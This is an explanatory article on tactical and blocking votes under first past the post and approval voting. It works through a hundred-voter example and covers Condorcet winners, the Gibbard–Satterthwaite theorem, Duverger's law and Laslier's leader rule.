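# Tactical voting under first past the post and approval voting, and the problem of voting to block a candidate

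## The two voting rules and what a tactical vote is

Tactical voting means choosing a ballot for its likely effect on the result, when that ballot differs from the one the voter would cast on preference alone. With two candidates for one office, nobody can do better than to vote for the one they prefer. When there are three or more, a voter's favourite may have no chance while two others compete for the lead, and many people then vote for someone they like less to keep out someone they like even less.

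Under first past the post, also known as plurality voting, each voter marks one candidate, and the candidate with the most votes wins, even without a majority. Britain, Canada and India elect their lower houses this way. Under approval voting, each voter marks as many candidates as they like, every mark counts as a full vote, and the candidate with the most marks wins. Voters don't rank candidates under either rule, but approval voting gives them more choices. With three candidates, and counting abstention, a voter has four choices under first past the post and seven under approval voting, where marking all three has the same effect as abstaining.

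In 1770 the French mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda objected that when voters mark a single name, several like-minded candidates can split a majority's votes and let a minority's candidate win. Weber recalls in *Approval Voting* that he proposed approval voting as a graduate student at Cornell University, after backing losing candidates in two elections. In one of them, the 1971 mayoral race in Ithaca, New York, the Democratic nominee won with 29.1 percent of the vote, while the Republican nominee and two independent Republicans together took 60.7 percent. Brams and Fishburn's 1978 article, also called *Approval Voting*, formally compared the rule with the other single-ballot systems that do not ask voters to rank the candidates.

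### One hundred voters

A small invented electorate makes the difficulty exact. One hundred voters choose among candidates A, B and C, and they fall into four groups.

| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | A | B | C |
| 25 | B | A | C |
| 27 | C | A | B |
| 18 | C | B | A |

If everyone votes for their first choice under first past the post, C wins with 45 votes to 30 for A and 25 for B. Yet C would lose a two-person contest against either rival by 55 votes to 45, because the other 55 voters all rank C last. If C dropped out, A would beat B by 57 to 43, because the 27 voters who rank C first and A second would join A's 30.

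A candidate who would beat each rival in a two-person contest is a Condorcet winner, named after the Marquis de Condorcet, who argued with Borda over how to pick a winner. A candidate who would lose to each rival is a Condorcet loser. Here A is the Condorcet winner, but first past the post has elected C, the Condorcet loser, whom a majority would reject in any head-to-head vote. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* gives a starker example with 21 voters, whose first choices split 8, 7 and 6. The plurality leader would lose to either rival by 13 to 8, and the plurality ranking is the reverse of the ranking by head-to-head majorities.

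The 55 voters who rank C last form a divided majority, meaning they outnumber C's supporters but disagree about whom they want instead. C still wins if they split their votes between two other candidates who each get fewer votes than C.

The 1970 race for a United States Senate seat in New York is an example of a split vote. The Conservative James Buckley won with 39 percent, while Richard Ottinger and Charles Goodell, both more liberal, took 37 and 24 percent. Brams and Fishburn thought it almost certain that a majority preferred either of them to Buckley. They also reported an estimate that under approval voting Goodell, who finished last, would have won with about 59 percent, to about 55 for each of the others. The official returns show the split, but it is much less clear who would have gained without it. Because the returns record only one choice per voter, the estimate depends on a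 reconstruction of what voters thought of all three men.

### Tactical votes and blocking votes

The 55 voters can defeat C even under first past the post. If 16 of the 25 voters who rank B first vote for A instead, A wins with 46 votes to C's 45 and B's 9. Those 16 votes are tactical. They are also blocking votes, meaning votes or approvals given to a less liked candidate to keep a worse one out.

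Under first past the post, tactical votes and votes to block a candidate are nearly the same ballots, because the only sensible reason to abandon a favourite is that the substitute may be in a close race with somebody worse. Under approval voting, a tactical vote need not block anyone the voter dislikes. For example, a voter who would happily approve both A and B may approve only A so that B does not overtake A.

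One more ballot changes the winner only when there is a tie or near tie for first place. Voting theorists call this a pivotal event, and much of the theory of tactical voting is about working out which pivotal events a voter should think likely. If 15 of B's supporters have switched to A, then A and C are tied on 45, and the next supporter of B to switch decides the election. If only one switches, A is still 14 votes short of C and the result is the same. The right ballot therefore depends on what a voter expects others to do, and a voter who expects wrongly can waste a vote either by deserting a favourite or by staying loyal. When enough voters reason this way, the field tends to shrink to two serious contenders, a tendency known as Duverger's law.

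*Definition and measurement of tactical voting* (2004), a research note on British elections, concludes that the situations in which a tactical vote may be a voter's best choice are broader and less well defined than earlier writers had realised. The definition must therefore rest mainly on two criteria: the voter supports a party other than their first choice, and does so to best influence who wins. Both are needed, so voting for a second-choice party out of affection for the local candidate is not tactical. Ballot papers do not show voters' motives, and much of the disagreement over how common tactical voting is comes from different ways of identifying them.

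A voter can think strategically without casting a tactical vote. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes strategic voters as those who choose the ballot they expect to bring about the outcome they most want, given what they know about other voters. That ballot is often a vote for their favourite, as when a supporter of A sees from the polls that A is C's strongest challenger and votes for A. The encyclopedia's standard example of a tactical vote is the American presidential election of 2000, when many people who ranked the third-party candidate Ralph Nader first voted for their second choice, typically Al Gore.

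### Two meanings of "insincere" under approval voting

If the same hundred voters use approval ballots, a voter who ranks B first, A second and C last can mark only B or mark both B and A. Marking only B is called a single-approval ballot, or "bullet vote". With three candidates, marking both B and A amounts to a vote against C, because it gives each of C's rivals one more vote and leaves the gap between them unchanged. This is the approval voting form of a blocking vote, and the voter can cast it without giving up B.

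A ballot with that added mark for A is still consistent with the voter's order of preference, because the voter prefers every candidate marked to every candidate left off. Brams and Fishburn, and most theorists after them, call any such ballot sincere, and Endriss, in *Vote Manipulation in the Presence of Multiple Sincere Ballots*, describes it as "without gaps". People sometimes call the added mark insincere, arguing that the voter does not really approve of A.

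An approval ballot is insincere, in this technical sense, if it has a gap, meaning that the voter approves one candidate but not another they like better. Brams and Fishburn give the example of a voter who ranks four candidates a, b, c, d and approves a and c but not b. In the hundred-voter example, a supporter of B who marked only A would also leave a gap. Under first past the post, the same voter has to cast that ballot to help block C. Whether a gap can ever help the voter under approval voting depends on the number of candidates and on what the voter knows about the other ballots.

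The terms "sincere" and "strategic" have no settled definitions. Weber calls approval voters sincere when they approve every candidate they rate above their average for the field, and strategic when they take the likely close races into account. Under this definition, sincerity depends on the strength of a voter's preferences as well as their order. If a supporter of B values the three candidates at 10 for B, 9 for A and 0 for C, the average is a little over 6, and the sincere ballot includes both B and A. If A is worth only 2, the average is 4, and the sincere ballot includes only B. A voter with these second values who adds A to stop C is not sincere in Weber's sense, even though the ballot includes everyone the voter prefers to A.

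Lehtinen (2008), in *The welfare consequences of strategic behaviour under approval and plurality voting*, distinguishes ballots with "holes", which specialists commonly regard as rare under approval voting, from strategic behaviour without holes, which is not rare. Merrill and Nagel (1987), in *The Effect of Approval Balloting on Strategic Voting under Alternative Decision Rules*, distinguished five forms of sincere and insincere approval voting. Much of the disagreement over whether approval voting "eliminates" insincerity arises because writers use the word differently. It is less confusing to reserve "insincere" for ballots with holes, and to call an added approval for a compromise candidate a blocking approval.

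A voter's ranking therefore does not determine their approval ballot, although it does determine their sincere vote under first past the post. In the example, if all hundred voters mark only their favourite, C wins with 45 votes to A's 30 and B's 25, as before. If B's 25 supporters also mark A, A wins with 55. If instead A's 30 supporters also mark B, while B's supporters mark only B, B wins with 55. None of these ballots has a gap, so all of them are sincere in the technical sense, yet the same preferences can elect the Condorcet winner, the Condorcet loser or the candidate in between.

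Theorists have argued about whether that flexibility is good or bad. The political scientist R. G. Niemi, quoted by Endriss, complained in 1984 that having several sincere ballots to choose from "almost begs voters to behave strategically". The flexibility also makes approval ballots harder to interpret, because a ballot marked for both A and B looks the same whether the voter finds A perfectly acceptable or approves A only to block C.

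### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

The philosopher Allan Gibbard in 1973 and the economist Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 independently proved that no ordinary voting rule can spare voters these calculations. Their theorem covers rules that pick a single winner from voters' rankings of all the candidates, without using chance. It assumes that there are at least three candidates, that voters may hold any ranking, and that every candidate would win under some combination of ballots. Under any such rule, either one voter is a dictator, whose first choice always wins, or there is some situation in which a voter gets a result they prefer by submitting a false ranking.

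Each condition matters. With two candidates, majority rule gives nobody a reason to misreport, and a rule that could only ever elect A or B would in effect be a two-candidate contest. Under a dictatorship, the dictator gains nothing by lying and nobody else can change the result. Endriss (2024) sets random rules aside in *Strategic Manipulation in Voting*, noting that chance can also remove the incentive to misreport. If officials drew one ballot at random and elected its top-ranked candidate, every voter's best ballot would be an honest ranking, though few electorates would accept such a rule.

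The theorem shows that any rule of this kind sometimes gives voters an opportunity to vote tactically. It does not show how often these opportunities arise or whether voters know enough to use them. A rule that rewarded misreporting in one election in a million would fail the test just as surely as one that rewarded it in every second election, so the theorem alone is not enough to choose between first past the post and approval voting.

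Approval voting also needs separate treatment because of two assumptions in the usual form of the theorem. Endriss points out that it assumes voters submit full rankings and that each ranking has just one matching sincere ballot. First past the post breaks only the first assumption, which is harmless because each voter still has one sincere vote. Under approval voting, voters don't submit rankings and several ballots can be equally sincere, so "handing in a false ranking" has no clear meaning.

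*Manipulation of Voting Schemes* (Gibbard, 1973) also contains a broader result that does apply to approval ballots. It derives the voting theorem from one about "game forms", meaning any scheme that turns people's individual choices into an outcome. Only a trivial game form can guarantee that every participant, whatever they want, has one choice that is best regardless of what the others do. Approval voting is not trivial. For example, the voter who ranks B, A, C should mark B and A if A and C are tied for the lead with B far behind. If A and B are tied with C far behind, the voter should mark B alone, because a mark for A would cancel the mark for B. No single ballot is best in both cases, even though both ballots are free of gaps.

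So approval voters may have to think tactically, but they never have to misstate their order of preference. Brams and Fishburn identified the only kind of voter who doesn't need to think tactically, one who sorts the candidates into two groups and is indifferent within each. That voter's best ballot always marks everyone in the better group. None of the hundred voters is like that, so the 55 who want to stop C must decide how far down their rankings to approve candidates.

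How voters actually make such choices has to be observed. In laboratory elections, the experimenter assigns voters' preferences and can therefore identify tactical votes, but the stakes are small. Surveys reach real voters but depend on what people remember and are willing to say about whom they preferred. Election returns cover everyone who voted but don't show how they ranked the candidates. Trials of approval ballots alongside official elections let voters mark the additional candidates that first past the post prevents them from marking, but no office is at stake. In a small number of binding approval elections, voters can do the same with an office at stake.

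## Theory: when to desert a favourite under first past the post

Under first past the post, a voter who ranks X first, Y second and Z last has two sensible choices, X or Y, because a vote for Z could only help the candidate the voter most wants to lose. The better choice depends on how much the voter cares about each result and which two candidates are most likely to tie for first place.

Let uX, uY and uZ stand for the value the voter puts on a win by each candidate, and let p(XY), p(XZ) and p(YZ) stand for the chance that each pair ties for first place among everyone else's votes. Now compare each ballot with staying at home. A vote for X makes X win instead of Y in one kind of close race, which is worth uX − uY, and instead of Z in another, which is worth uX − uZ. A vote for Y makes Y win instead of Z, which is worth uY − uZ, but if X and Y are level it makes the wrong one win and costs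 the voter uX − uY. Putting the two together, the voter does better to desert X for Y when

p(YZ)·(uY − uZ) > 2·p(XY)·(uX − uY) + p(XZ)·(uX − uZ)

The 2 comes from the fact that a switch takes a vote from X and gives one to Y, changing the gap between them by two. One ballot sometimes breaks a tie and sometimes creates one, which a coin toss then settles. In a large electorate these cases are about equally likely, and each is worth half the difference in value, so a single p covers both. Palfrey (1989), in *A Mathematical Proof of Duverger's Law*, derives the same rule from exact vote counts. He settles ties alphabetically, and the 2 appears as two situations, one with X and Y level and one with X a vote behind.

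Suppose the voter values X at 10, Y at 6 and Z at 0. Only the relative sizes of the three chances matter, so let the chance of an X–Y tie be 1 and that of an X–Z tie be 2. If the chance of a Y–Z tie is 10, the left side is 10 × 6 = 60 and the right side is 2 × 1 × 4 + 2 × 10 = 28, so the voter should desert X. If it is only 4, the left side falls to 24 and the voter should stay with X, even though a Y–Z tie is still twice as likely as an X–Z tie.

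Palfrey credits the political scientist Gary Cox with showing that a voter has reason to desert only if they expect the second choice to get more votes than the favourite, and that even then desertion may be a mistake. Strength of preference also matters. A voter who values Y at 9 instead of 6 should desert even when the figure for a Y–Z tie is 4, because the left side is 36 and the right side is 22. A voter who thinks Y is as bad as Z should never desert, because the left side is zero.

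### Expectations that confirm themselves

The chances in this rule depend on how other people vote, and those people face the same calculation. Myerson and Weber (1993), in *A Theory of Voting Equilibria*, dealt with this circularity by defining a voting equilibrium, in which voters hold beliefs about which pairs of candidates are in contention, each casts the best ballot given those beliefs, and the result is consistent with them. Myerson and Weber proved that at least one such equilibrium always exists. The set of equilibria can differ substantially between voting systems.

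The hundred voters have several equilibria. If everyone expects A and C to be the contenders, all 25 of B's supporters should vote for A, who then beats C by 55 to 45, and the expectation proves correct. If everyone expects B and C to be the contenders, A's 30 supporters should vote for B, who wins by 55 to 45. A majority prefers A to B, but no supporter of A can change the result alone. Osborne (2025), in *Models in Political Economy*, proves that both equilibria exist in a divided majority of this kind, however popular the two challengers are relative to each other. Palfrey points out that any pair of candidates can be the expected contenders. If everyone wrote off C, C's 45 supporters would desert and A would win.

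C's opponents can defeat C without all voting for the same candidate. A wins if 16 of B's supporters switch to A, and B wins if 21 of A's 30 supporters switch to B. Each camp would prefer the other to switch, so the choice is a contest between them as well as a problem of information.

There is also a bad equilibrium in which C wins. If everyone is certain that the votes will fall 45, 30 and 25, no single ballot changes the result, so nobody has a reason to switch. Osborne shows that a little doubt is enough to upset this. Suppose a supporter of B thinks there is a small chance that enough other supporters of B will switch to A to bring A level with C, and no chance of any other close race. However small that chance, voting for A is the only sensible choice, because the ballot makes no difference in any other case.

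Which equilibrium voters reach therefore depends on their beliefs about the race. Myerson (1999), in *Theoretical comparisons of electoral systems*, sketches how they could reach one. Early polls and endorsements rank the candidates, and some supporters of the weaker ones move to whichever of the top two they prefer. The next poll shows the weaker candidates further behind, and more of their supporters leave, until those candidates have almost no votes. Myerson admits that this account is informal and has no rigorous theory of stability behind it. Palfrey's model is static and doesn't explain where expectations come from, but Palfrey names past results, polls and media commentary as the likely sources.

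Past results can keep voters in a bad equilibrium. Myerson imagines two equally corrupt old parties, one on the left and one on the right, and two new parties that offer the same policies honestly. Every voter would prefer the honest party on their own side. But if they all expect the old parties to be the contenders, a left-wing voter who switches to the honest left party gives up any influence over the only race a ballot is likely to decide. One of the corrupt parties then wins, as everyone expected. In another equilibrium, nobody votes for the corrupt parties and everyone is better off, but the last election gives voters no reason to expect that outcome.

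Myerson and Weber distinguish campaigning that changes what voters want from campaigning that changes only who they think can win. A leaflet saying that only A can beat C is the second kind, and it can move B's supporters to A without improving their opinion of A. *One Person Many Votes* (2008), a paper on majorities split between candidates like A and B, treats multiple equilibria as a weakness of electoral systems because they leave elections open to this kind of manipulation and to coordination failures.

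### Duverger's law and its proof

Around 1870 the English lawyer Henry Droop observed that electors come to regard votes as "thrown away" unless they go to one of the two parties with a real chance of winning. In 1951 the French political scientist Maurice Duverger called this the psychological factor behind two-party politics. He added a mechanical factor, that first past the post gives small parties a smaller share of seats than of votes. Palfrey formalised the psychological factor as a theorem.

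In Palfrey's model there are three candidates, and each voter's favourite is worth 1, their last choice 0 and their second choice some number v in between. Voters' preferences are independent draws from a distribution that everyone knows. Dividing the decision rule through gives a cut-off for v, above which the voter deserts:

v > (2·p(XY) + p(XZ)) / (2·p(XY) + p(YZ))

In the example above, v was 0.6. When the figure for a Y–Z tie was 10, the cut-off was one third, so the voter deserted. When it was 4, the cut-off was two thirds, so the same voter stayed.

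The proof works because, as the electorate grows, a tie for first place involving the third-placed candidate becomes rarer much faster than a tie between the top two, and the ratio of the first chance to the second shrinks to zero. Osborne calculates the chances for an electorate with the same 45, 30 and 25 percent shares of first choices as the hundred voters. When everyone votes for their favourite and there are more than about 320 voters, the race between C and the stronger challenger accounts for over 99 percent of a voter's chance of being decisive.

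Suppose that in very large electorates a third candidate kept a steady share of the vote, smaller than either of the other two. The cut-off for that candidate's supporters would fall to zero, so all of them would desert, and nobody else would have a reason to switch to the candidate. The candidate's share would then be zero, which contradicts the assumption. Palfrey shows that the argument also works with more than three candidates, since everybody votes for whichever of the two front-runners they prefer.

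The theorem makes an exception for exact ties. If two trailing parties are level behind a dominant one, neither party's supporters have a reason to desert it. Palfrey thinks this was the case in India while the Congress Party faced several smaller parties of roughly equal strength. The theorem also applies to only one contest at a time. Palfrey says Canada has kept more than two parties nationally because different provinces have different leading pairs. Finally, the theorem is about large electorates, and Osborne cautions that how large they must be depends on how strongly people prefer their favourites. The number of voters needed could be a hundred or a billion.

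*Strategic Voting Equilibria under the Single Nontransferable Vote* (Cox, 1994) extended the result to districts where each voter has one vote but several candidates win seats. In the most natural equilibria, M + 1 candidates get votes in a district with M seats, so two get votes in a district with one seat. The paper also proposed an index of desertion, the second loser's votes divided by the first loser's. With one seat, this is the third-placed candidate's votes divided by the runner-up's, and it is zero if all of the third candidate's supporters desert. In the hundred-voter example, the index is 25/30, or 0.83, when everyone votes sincerely, and 9/45, or 0.2, when sixteen of B's supporters have moved to A.

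Cox found a second kind of equilibrium, in which the ratio is close to 1. Myatt explains in a 2004 working paper, *On the Theory of Strategic Voting*, that a precise fraction of the second candidate's supporters switch to the third, so the two finish almost level. If two or three of A's supporters voted for B, A and B would have about 27 or 28 votes each, and nobody could tell which of them was better placed to catch C. When the A–C and B–C ties are equally likely, a voter following the decision rule always stays with their favourite, so desertion stops and C wins. Cox saw a possible case in the Scottish constituency of Ross and Cromarty in 1970, where the Liberal and Labour candidates nearly tied and the Conservative won.

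Few theorists expect this balance to last. Myerson notes that if one of the tied challengers slips, voters take that candidate less seriously, and the candidate loses more support. The balance also requires exactly the right number of people to desert the more popular challenger for the less popular one. It is more plausibly explained by voters staying put because they don't know who is second than by tactical calculation.

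Duverger's law may not depend on tactical voting. *Duverger's Law Without Strategic Voting* attributes the law to candidates' decisions alone, partly because survey researchers have doubted that enough voters behave tactically. If candidates with no chance of winning don't stand, voters don't have to desert them.

### Why desertion is usually partial

The 1970 Senate race in New York fits neither equilibrium. Goodell's vote was 66 percent of Ottinger's, far from both zero and a tie. Together they took 3,605,704 votes to Buckley's 2,288,190, so either of them needed about 63.5 percent of their combined vote to win, and Ottinger got 60.2 percent. He would have won if about one Goodell voter in twelve had switched to him.

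Myatt (2007), in the published version of *On the Theory of Strategic Voting*, blames an assumption that Palfrey, Cox, and Myerson and Weber share. In their models everybody knows how popular each candidate is, and knows that everybody else knows it, so the only uncertainty comes from the random draw of voters, which averages out in a large electorate. Myatt instead gives each voter a private and imperfect impression of which challenger is ahead, based on their own preferences and on conversations with others. All the voters in the model want to defeat the same candidate, and a challenger needs more than a fixed share of their votes to do so.

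When voters rely on private impressions, tactical voting by others makes each voter more cautious about deserting a favourite. Suppose one of the 55 voters who oppose C has mostly met supporters of A. If everyone else votes sincerely, A can tie with C only if 45 of the 55 prefer A, and B can tie with C only if 45 prefer B. These electorates are so different that the voter's experience makes the first look much more likely. Now suppose that everyone else votes on their impressions. A modest lead for A, perhaps 32 to 23, might be enough to draw the remaining votes A needs, and a modest lead for B would do the same for B. A few conversations are poor evidence of whether the split is 32 to 23 or 23 to 32, so the two ties look about equally likely and the voter has less reason to desert.

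Myatt calls this negative feedback, and it leads to a single equilibrium in which some supporters of the weaker challenger desert and others don't. Some people also switch in the wrong direction because their impressions are mistaken, though on balance the stronger challenger gains. Such switching can cancel out, as in an exercise of Osborne's where each voter asks two people chosen at random how they will vote, and deserts only if one backs the rival challenger and one backs C. Among the hundred voters, about seven of A's supporters then vote for B and about seven of B's for A. Nearly a quarter of C's opponents vote tactically, but C still wins by 45 to 30 to 25.

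The result changes if all voters see the same reliable poll. Each voter then knows which way the others will lean, and once the poll is precise enough relative to private impressions, Myatt's model gives the complete desertion that Palfrey found. Such polls were rare in the 1997 British election, which Myatt studied. There were 47 national polls but only 29 constituency polls, which covered 26 of the 659 seats. Of the voters in that year's British Election Survey who expected their party to come second, 68.5 percent saw it come third.

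Myatt also disputes the usual view that tactical voting should be most common where the result is close. The incentive depends on how likely one tie is compared with another, and a closer race makes both likelier. Once the model takes account of how far a voter's favourite trails, the incentive to desert rises with the winner's margin. Myatt cites British estimates for 1987, 1992 and 1997 that also show this, though the effect is weak. Cox's later book, *Making Votes Count*, suggests a limit to this pattern. According to *Cox*, adambrown.info's notes on the book, Duverger's law fails when there is a sure winner, because supporters of minor candidates then have no reason to vote tactically. It also fails when voters look beyond the present election, or when many are indifferent between the other candidates.

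Myatt applied the model to the 270 English constituencies where the Conservatives took between a third and a half of the three main parties' vote in 1997. If each voter knew as much as someone who had questioned five people at random, the model implies that the Conservatives lost 47 seats to tactical voting. It also implies that about 26 percent of the trailing party's supporters would have deserted if they had judged the race correctly, which is encouragingly close to a separate survey-based estimate of 24.4 percent. The seat estimate is only a rough guide, because it ranges from 18 if each voter had questioned two people to 77 if each had questioned twenty. The calculation also assumes that all Labour and Liberal Democrat voters ranked the Conservatives last, which Myatt says was untrue of many Liberal Democrats.

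### The objection that one vote never decides

In all these models, voters weigh the chance that their ballot decides the election, which is tiny in a large electorate. With Osborne's 45, 30 and 25 percent shares and sincere voting, it falls below one in a thousand with more than 300 voters, and below one in ten thousand with more than 430. Somebody motivated only by that chance would not vote. People who do vote must have some other reason, which may be unrelated to which candidates are likely to tie.

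Part of the answer is that the figures exaggerate how unlikely a tie is. They are calculated as if everyone knew the true vote shares, in which case a tie would take a very unlikely random draw of voters. In Myatt's model nobody knows the shares, and doubling the number of voters only halves the chance of a tie.

The usual reply is that the size of the chance doesn't matter. Multiplying every p in the decision rule by a millionth leaves the ratio at 60 to 28. Myerson therefore describes a rational voter as one who asks which ballot would be best if a close race did occur. On this view, people may go to the polls for any reason (Palfrey's list includes a sense of duty and badgering by a spouse or a union official), and once they are there, voting tactically takes no extra effort.

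This reply works only if voters care about nothing except the result when they mark the ballot. Suppose that one unit on the scale of tie chances is one in ten million. The gain from deserting in the first example, 60 minus 28, is then about three millionths of a point, on a scale where the favourite's victory is worth 10. A voter who gets more pleasure than that from voting for the favourite will stay loyal. Myatt answers that people may care more about a result that affects more people, so the stake grows as the chance of a tie shrinks. That reasonably describes a public-spirited voter, but it is an extra assumption that the argument needs.

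Expressive voting means voting to show support rather than to affect the outcome. It explains why people turn out in large elections, and Osborne notes that expressive voters may vote sincerely however large the electorate is. It does not explain why anyone deserts a favourite, unless they want to express opposition to C.

Group-minded voting explains both. Such a voter asks what people like them should do, and then does their part. The answer matters for B's 25 supporters because sixteen of them can decide the election together, though none can alone. Bouton and Ogden (2017), in *Ethical Voting in Multicandidate Elections*, modelled such voters under first past the post. In equilibrium, either everyone votes for their favourite or two candidates take all the votes, and the same election never allows both outcomes. Over a wide range of cases there is only one equilibrium, so the outcome depends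 less on polls and habit than in Myerson and Weber's model.

Other theorists also model the individual voter, but without probabilities. *On Condorcet’s Jury Theorem with Abstention* (2025) lists several such models, including one from 1974 in which voters minimise their greatest possible regret. A voter who follows that rule never deserts their favourite. With values of 10, 6 and 0 for X, Y and Z, the worst regret after voting for X is 6, if Y and Z tie, and the worst after voting for Y is 10, if X and Z tie. The problem, as Meir, Lev and Rosenschein observe in *A Local-Dominance Theory of Voting Equilibria* (2014), is that such a voter ignores the polls and treats every result as possible.

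In Meir and colleagues' model, a voter takes the expected scores from an imperfect poll and considers every result reasonably close to them, without estimating how likely each one is. The voter abandons a candidate only when another vote would do at least as well in all of those results and better in some. In their example, the poll gives a 45 votes, b 40 and c 15. A supporter of c who prefers b to a sees that a and b might tie and that c can't catch either, and so votes for b. Meir and colleagues proved that voters who start from sincere votes and revise them in this way soon settle into an equilibrium. In their simulations, most of the votes usually ended up with two candidates, and the winners were generally better than under sincere voting.

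For the hundred voters, the outcome depends on how far they trust the poll. If a supporter of B believes that the figures of 45 for C, 30 for A and 25 for B are each accurate to within six points, neither A nor B can catch C, so no vote matters and the voter stays with B. If the margin of error is eight points, A might catch C but B can't, so the voter moves to A. If it is twelve points, B might catch C as well, so the voter stays with B.

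## Theory: whom a tactical voter approves under approval voting

A supporter of B who can also approve A has to decide whether the extra approval is more likely to stop C or to defeat B.

With three candidates, a tactical voter only has to decide whether to approve the middle one. Suppose again that a voter values X at 10, Y at 6 and Z at 0. Approving X changes the result only if it moves X into a tie for first place or into first place alone. The voter likes nobody better than X, so approving X never does harm, however other people vote, and sometimes helps. Approving Z, like voting for Z under first past the post, can only do harm. Brams and Fishburn proved that both points hold for any number of candidates. With three candidates, this leaves two of the voter's seven choices, which are to approve X alone or to approve both X and Y.

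Under approval voting a tactical voter never has to abandon their favourite, and this can decide an election. *On stable outcomes of approval, plurality, and negative plurality games* (De Sinopoli, Iannantuoni and Pimienta, 2015) describes an electorate in which everybody ranks *a* first, half rank *b* second and half rank *c* second. Under first past the post, if people expect *b* and *c* to be the contenders, half of them vote for *b* and half for *c*. Nobody gains by changing, because a voter who went back to *a* would break the tie in favour of the candidate they like least. Under approval voting everybody approves *a*, so *a* wins.

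### When to approve the second choice

Once the voter has marked X, a mark for Y matters in two kinds of close race. If Y and Z are level, it elects Y instead of Z, a gain of uY − uZ. If X and Y are level, it cancels the mark for X, at a cost of uX − uY. A tie between X and Z doesn't come into it, because a mark for Y changes neither score. The voter should therefore approve Y when

p(YZ)·(uY − uZ) > p(XY)·(uX − uY)

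Suppose the chance of an X–Y tie is 1 and that of a Y–Z tie is 4, on the same relative scale as before. The left side is 4 × 6 = 24 and the right side is 1 × 4 = 4, so the voter adds Y. Under first past the post, with the chance of an X–Z tie at 2, the same voter compared 24 with 28 and stayed loyal to X. Of the 24 points that have gone from the right side, 20 were the cost of deserting X in a race against Z, which the voter no longer has to pay. The other 4 go because the mark for Y now narrows the gap between X and Y by one vote instead of two. (The comparison holds the tie chances fixed. In practice they would differ between the two rules, because everybody else would be voting differently too.)

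If X is worth 1, Z is worth 0 and Y is worth some number v in between, the rule becomes a cut-off. The voter approves Y when

v > p(XY) / (p(XY) + p(YZ))

The cut-off here is one fifth, compared with two thirds under first past the post. On the original scale, the voter would approve Y at any value above 2. When the two ties are equally likely, the cut-off is one half, which gives the ballot that Weber calls sincere. Durand, Macé and Núñez (2023), in *Voter coordination in elections*, prove that such a cut-off exists for every voter even when three-way ties are possible, and that it approaches a fixed value as the electorate grows.

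### The leader rule

*Strategic approval voting in a large electorate* (Laslier, 2006) shows that in a large electorate a voter can find the best ballot by a much simpler procedure than estimating the chance of every tie. The model assumes that officials have a tiny, independent chance of failing to record each mark on each ballot. Suppose a voter expects all the candidates to finish with different scores. Any candidate who is not leading is then more likely to tie with the leader than with anyone else, and as the electorate grows this tie becomes so much more likely that the voter can ignore the candidate's other possible ties. The leader is most likely to tie with the runner-up.

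The voter should therefore approve every candidate they prefer to the expected leader, and approve the leader too if they prefer the leader to the expected runner-up. Laslier later named this the leader rule. The strength of the voter's preferences doesn't matter, because one of the two ties is far more likely than the other, which pushes the cut-off to 0 or 1. The voter needs to know only their own ranking of the candidates and which two are expected to finish first and second.

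Suppose the hundred voters follow this rule, starting from a poll that shows their first choices.

| Poll | A | B | C | Ballots that voters choose after seeing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 25 | 45 | The 55 who rank C last mark A and B; the 45 who rank C first mark C |
| 2 | 55 | 55 | 45 | 30 mark A; 25 mark B; 27 mark C and A; 18 mark C and B |
| 3 | 57 | 43 | 45 | 30 mark A; 25 mark B and A; 27 mark C; 18 mark C and B |
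| 4 | 55 | 43 | 45 | No change |

In the first poll C leads, so everyone who ranks C last approves both A and B, which puts A and B level on 55. The rule does not cover exact ties, but it gives the same ballots whichever of the two voters treat as the leader, because the race is now between A and B. Supporters of A and B therefore stop approving each other's candidate. This would have put C back in the lead (the Burr dilemma) if C's supporters had not changed their ballots. But 27 of C's supporters prefer A to B, and with C apparently beaten they approve A as well.

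In the third poll, C is back in second place, two votes ahead of B. B's 25 supporters approve A again, the 27 stop approving A, and the scores settle at A 55, C 45 and B 43. At that point 43 people approve two candidates. Of these, 25 are B's supporters, who approve A to block C and so defeat C. The other 18 rank C first and A last, and they approve B in an unsuccessful attempt to block A.

A's final score of 55 is the number of voters who prefer A to the runner-up, C. The other scores, 45 for C and 43 for B, are the numbers of voters who prefer each of them to A. Laslier proved that the scores follow this pattern in every voting equilibrium without ties, so the winner of such an equilibrium must be a Condorcet winner. If a Condorcet winner exists and has a single closest rival, there is exactly one equilibrium, and the Condorcet winner wins it.

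Under first past the post, the hundred voters could also settle on B, because expecting B and C to be the contenders led them to vote in a way that made it true. Under the leader rule, the same expectation puts A ahead. If a poll shows B first and C second, A's 30 supporters approve A and B, and the 27 who rank C first and A second approve C and A. A then has 57 approvals, B 55 and C 45. Within two more polls, the scores return to 55 for A, 43 for B and 45 for C.

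Without a Condorcet winner, the polls never settle. Suppose 35 voters rank the candidates A > B > C, 33 rank them B > C > A, and 32 rank them C > A > B. Then 65 prefer C to A, 68 prefer B to C, and 67 prefer A to B. Whoever leads, about two thirds of voters prefer one particular rival and approve that rival, so the lead passes from A to C to B and back to A.

Even when there is a Condorcet winner, Laslier's theorem describes an equilibrium and does not guarantee that voters reach it. It also assumes that voters agree on who will finish second. In the example, C and B are only two votes apart. Suppose B's supporters expect B to finish second, and C's supporters expect C to. B's supporters then mark B alone, and those of C's supporters who rank A next mark C alone. A gets 30 votes, B gets 43, and C wins with 45. The Condorcet loser can therefore win if each camp is only slightly optimistic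 about its own candidate, as many British voters were in 1997.

### When a ballot with a gap pays

With three candidates, a voter who always approves the favourite and never approves the worst cannot leave a gap, but with four, a gap can sometimes be the best choice. Suppose a voter values W at 10, X at 7, Y at 3 and Z at 0, and thinks the only likely ties are between W and X and between Y and Z. Brams and Fishburn described how this could happen. The other voters form two blocs, one approving W and X and the other approving Y and Z, so W and X get the same number of approvals from them, as do Y and Z. The voter doesn't know which bloc is larger, but expects them to differ by more than one vote.

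If either bloc is equally likely to be the larger, and officials break ties by lot, the four sensible ballots have these values.

| Ballot | W–X bloc larger | Y–Z bloc larger | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | 10 | 1.5 | 5.75 |
| W, X | 8.5 | 1.5 | 5 |
| W, X, Y | 8.5 | 3 | 5.75 |
| W, Y | 10 | 3 | 6.5 |

The voter does best by approving W and Y, the first and third choices. This ballot elects W if it decides between W and X, and Y if it decides between Y and Z. Any ballot without a gap gives up at least one of these advantages.

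This case depends on the two races staying separate. Leaving X out is better only while 3·p(WX) is greater than 4·p(XY) + 7·p(XZ). If W–X and Y–Z ties each have a relative chance of 1, and the relative chance of an X–Z tie rises from 0 to 0.5, the left side is 3 and the right side becomes 3.5, so the voter should mark X.

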